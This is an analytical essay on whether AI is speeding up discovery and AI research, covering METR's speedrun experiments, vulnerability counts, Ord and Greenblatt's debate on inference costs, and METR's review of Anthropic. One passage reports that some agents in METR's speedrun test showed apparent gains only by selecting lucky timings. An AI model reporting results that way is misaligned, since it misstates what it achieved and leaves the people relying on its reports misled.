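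The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The official history credits AI agents, each with a human co-contributor, in four of these records. METR (2026) classified every record by how original its idea was, and rated the ideas in those four as shallow or moderate in depth. Two of the four cut the time by only about 1% each. The most influential human contribution, a training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models later adopted the method.

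This is only weak evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people, because METR found that four human records picked at random from recent months would look much the same. The contest also doesn't record failed attempts or the compute used for each success, so nobody can calculate the agents' success rate.

In July, METR (2026) tested agents directly on the speedrun to estimate each one's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than the agent. METR put the human cost at about $2,500 per 1% improvement, based on interviews with two prolific contributors and a language model's estimates of the effort behind recent records. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, so human research on this problem is also a search with a low success rate.

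The agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR re-ran their final programs, because the agents had only selected lucky timings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,000 buys 20 hours of work, which is less than either of Cunningham and Shetty's figures. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, since the human price covers only labour while most of the agents' costs were for experiments. But METR thinks cheaper experiments would not have changed the horizons dramatically, because the agents' progress flattened out.

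The speedrun therefore supports the apple-picking model, at least for AI models available by July. The mathematical results of the autumn fit only part of it. In the spring, Terence Tao had suggested that the next big advance in AI models might allow them to solve a few more of the open Erdős problems. Many open problems were solved when a new AI model arrived, as the apple-picking model predicts, but the batch contained 372 results, and experts considered some of the ideas deep. The apple-picking model cannot predict such a large rise in λ, because it takes the agents' reach as given.

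Its main prediction about a single generation is also untested in mathematics, because OpenAI has not published a second run on the same 4,000 problems.

### Where discovery has sped up

METR's survey *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, published in August 2026, used public records to check whether AI had changed the pace of discovery since about January. It found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics, and no clear acceleration in optimisation.

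| Field | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in all of 2025 | 39 by August 5 |
| Vulnerabilities in cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 in all of 2025 | 36 by June 24 |
| Vulnerabilities in Firefox | 210 in all of 2025 | 342 by August 4 |
| New combinatorics papers | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Strength of the chess engine Stockfish | about 50 Elo points a year since 2013 | no change in pace |

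AI tools found at least 18 of the 39 OpenSSL vulnerabilities. The count overstates the gain in security, because discoveries of more severe vulnerabilities generally accelerated less. Across all software, the number of vulnerabilities discovered rose by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers are known to have used rose by 10%. Some of that difference may be due to delay, since attackers can take months or years to use a vulnerability.

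The evidence from mathematics was weak when METR collected it. A count of papers is a poor measure of their value, and AI had helped to settle only three problems from the well-known lists that METR checked. The results of September, October and November came later, so "some acceleration" is now far too low an estimate for mathematics.

METR examined seven series that track progress in optimisation, including the nanoGPT speedrun, Stockfish, data compression and the computation theoretically needed to multiply large matrices. Progress did not clearly speed up in any of them, although AI had set the latest record in one, a contest to train an image classifier quickly.

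METR offers four possible reasons for the differences between fields: people may have spent more on AI in some fields, some problems may be harder for language models, companies may keep some discoveries secret, and some fields may have better data. It mentions the effort of checking results only in passing, noting that fields with a single measure of progress usually need little effort to validate results.

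Easy verification is not enough to produce acceleration, since all seven optimisation series have results that are fairly easy to check, yet none clearly accelerated. The number of targets probably matters too. A search for vulnerabilities can cover thousands of programs, many of which no AI has examined before. In the apple-picking model, these programs are a large orchard with many unpicked trees, whereas a contest like the speedrun is a single tree that skilled people have been picking for years.

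Checking a result can also take longer than expected. Proving that a program trains a model 1% faster requires averaging many noisy runs, whereas many security flaws are confirmed as soon as a program crashes. METR's agents spent 70–90% of most budgets on experiments.

Differences in spending probably explain part of the rise in vulnerabilities found, since Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million of model use for finding and fixing them. Secrecy could partly explain why no acceleration has appeared in optimisation. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and laboratories have little reason to publish every such gain. Anthropic also limits how much its public Fable 5 model helps with developing frontier language models, which could slow outsiders' progress in this field.

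### Whether progress depends on rising spending

A forecast based on the length of tasks that AI can complete should also account for price. If models manage longer tasks only because users pay for more and more computing per task, it will eventually be cheaper to have people do the work.

Toby Ord has argued that most of the recent gains in AI came from longer reasoning, and from this he concluded in 2025 that advanced AI would probably take longer to arrive.

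*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) estimates the price of AI agents per hour of human work replaced. Ord used a METR chart of how each model's time horizon grows with spending, and divided the cost by the time horizon. At their most economical point, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer, but the price rose steeply as they approached their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

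Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but noted that the chart covered few models, that the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were partly estimates, and that he had not plotted cost against release date.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied in February 2026 that a higher bill may just reflect a larger task, so cost should be measured as a fraction of human cost. In his account, an AI agent's costs at first grow in proportion to the length of the task, as a person's do, and then grow faster as the agent nears its limit. A better model's costs stay proportional up to longer tasks. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on much higher spending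 relative to human cost. The graphs in his post use made-up data, so they illustrate the distinction but aren't evidence of which kind of progress occurred.

In the comments on the post, Ord noted that the METR curves partly support Greenblatt. For short tasks, some models' horizons grow much faster than their costs. But newer OpenAI models did not always do better than older ones at the same cost, and even the most economical points were becoming more expensive per hour. Greenblatt answered that METR had drawn the curves by cutting agents off partway through. An agent that submits its answer only near the end of its budget therefore looks worse at low cost than it would if it had planned for a smaller budget. Ord accepted this point.

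Dividing the spending limit by the time horizon can also exaggerate the hourly price. Suppose a model completes typical one-hour tasks for $1 and a few four-hour tasks for $10. Raising the limit from $1 to $10 counts the four-hour successes, which might lengthen the estimated horizon to an hour and a half. Ord's method would then give a price of almost $7 an hour, even though most tasks of about that length still cost close to $1.

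A comment on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* proposes a more direct test that compares how quickly costs and time horizons double. If horizons double every four months and costs double every six, horizons grow eightfold in a year and costs grow fourfold, so the cost per hour of time horizon halves. If costs doubled faster than horizons, the cost per hour would rise and Ord's concern would be justified.

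Ord's evidence shows that models become expensive near their limits, but it only weakly supports the claim that each new generation costs more for the same work. High spending on search may also be temporary, because developers can train later models on the successful attempts.

### When the verifier is a training run

In AI research, the final check on an idea is often an expensive experiment. METR notes in its July study that the effect of a change to pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, may not be clear until a developer has spent millions of dollars on computing. Other work, such as making a finished model run faster or improving its prompts, is much cheaper to check.

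The time and money each test takes determine how far search can go. Autoresearch tried about 35 changes for each one it kept, so at five minutes per test, each improvement took about three hours on one chip. If each test were a $1 million training run, each improvement would cost $35 million at the same success rate. A model whose ideas worked ten times as often would cut that to $3.5 million.

Laboratories avoid most of this expense by testing ideas on small models first. A small test is an imperfect verifier, though, because some changes help only small models and others help only large ones. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that the benefits of new algorithms have tended to grow with compute. A search that relies on small tests may therefore discard some of the most valuable ideas.

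Suppose one idea in 100 works at full scale, and a small test passes half of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. About 9% of the ideas that pass will work at full scale. A laboratory then needs about 11 large runs per success instead of 100, but it loses half of its good ideas. Running more agents on the small test produces more candidates but doesn't change either figure. Improving them requires a better test or a model that can judge which ideas will work at full scale.

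### What the laboratories' results show

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

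Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

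AI may have helped by running many more experiments that need little compute, choosing better experiments, or saving researchers time on programming, but these figures don't separate those effects. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, which suggests that people still supplied much of the judgement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't determine how much each effect contributed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

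Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own work in October 2026. AI may still have helped, for instance by keeping progress steady as improvements became harder to find. The two companies may also have measured their progress differently.

Forecasts of full automation depend on the source of any speed-up. In February, a simple model by METR's Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. A lasting doubling in the pace of research would bring that date forward, unless the model already allowed for it. But a doubling that came from easy improvements could fade before AI could do the rest of the work.

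### Telling search from competence

Several measurements would help to show which kind of acceleration is happening.

| Measurement | Mostly search | Mostly competence |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments per successful improvement | Steady or rising | Falling |
| An older model given the same budget | Nearly matches the newer one | Falls well short |
| Type of work that speeds up | Mainly work with quick, cheap checks | Also work that needs large training runs |
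| Small-scale improvements that work at full scale | A steady or falling share | A rising share |

The comparison with an older model is the most informative measure. A laboratory could run it on its own research problems, starting both models from the same code. The number of experiments per improvement is easier to track, but it can rise even as models get better, because the remaining improvements are harder to find.

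The pace of progress is, by itself, a poor basis for forecasting automated research. Cunningham and Shetty expect a series of one-time jumps to look like smooth growth when companies release models every few weeks or months. Expenditure horizons would be more informative, especially on problems that no agent has worked on before. If agents' horizons grow from thousands of dollars to millions, people will be needed for a shrinking share of the work. If agents are more cost-effective than people at every budget, there is no longer a horizon, and that kind of research is automated by many definitions.
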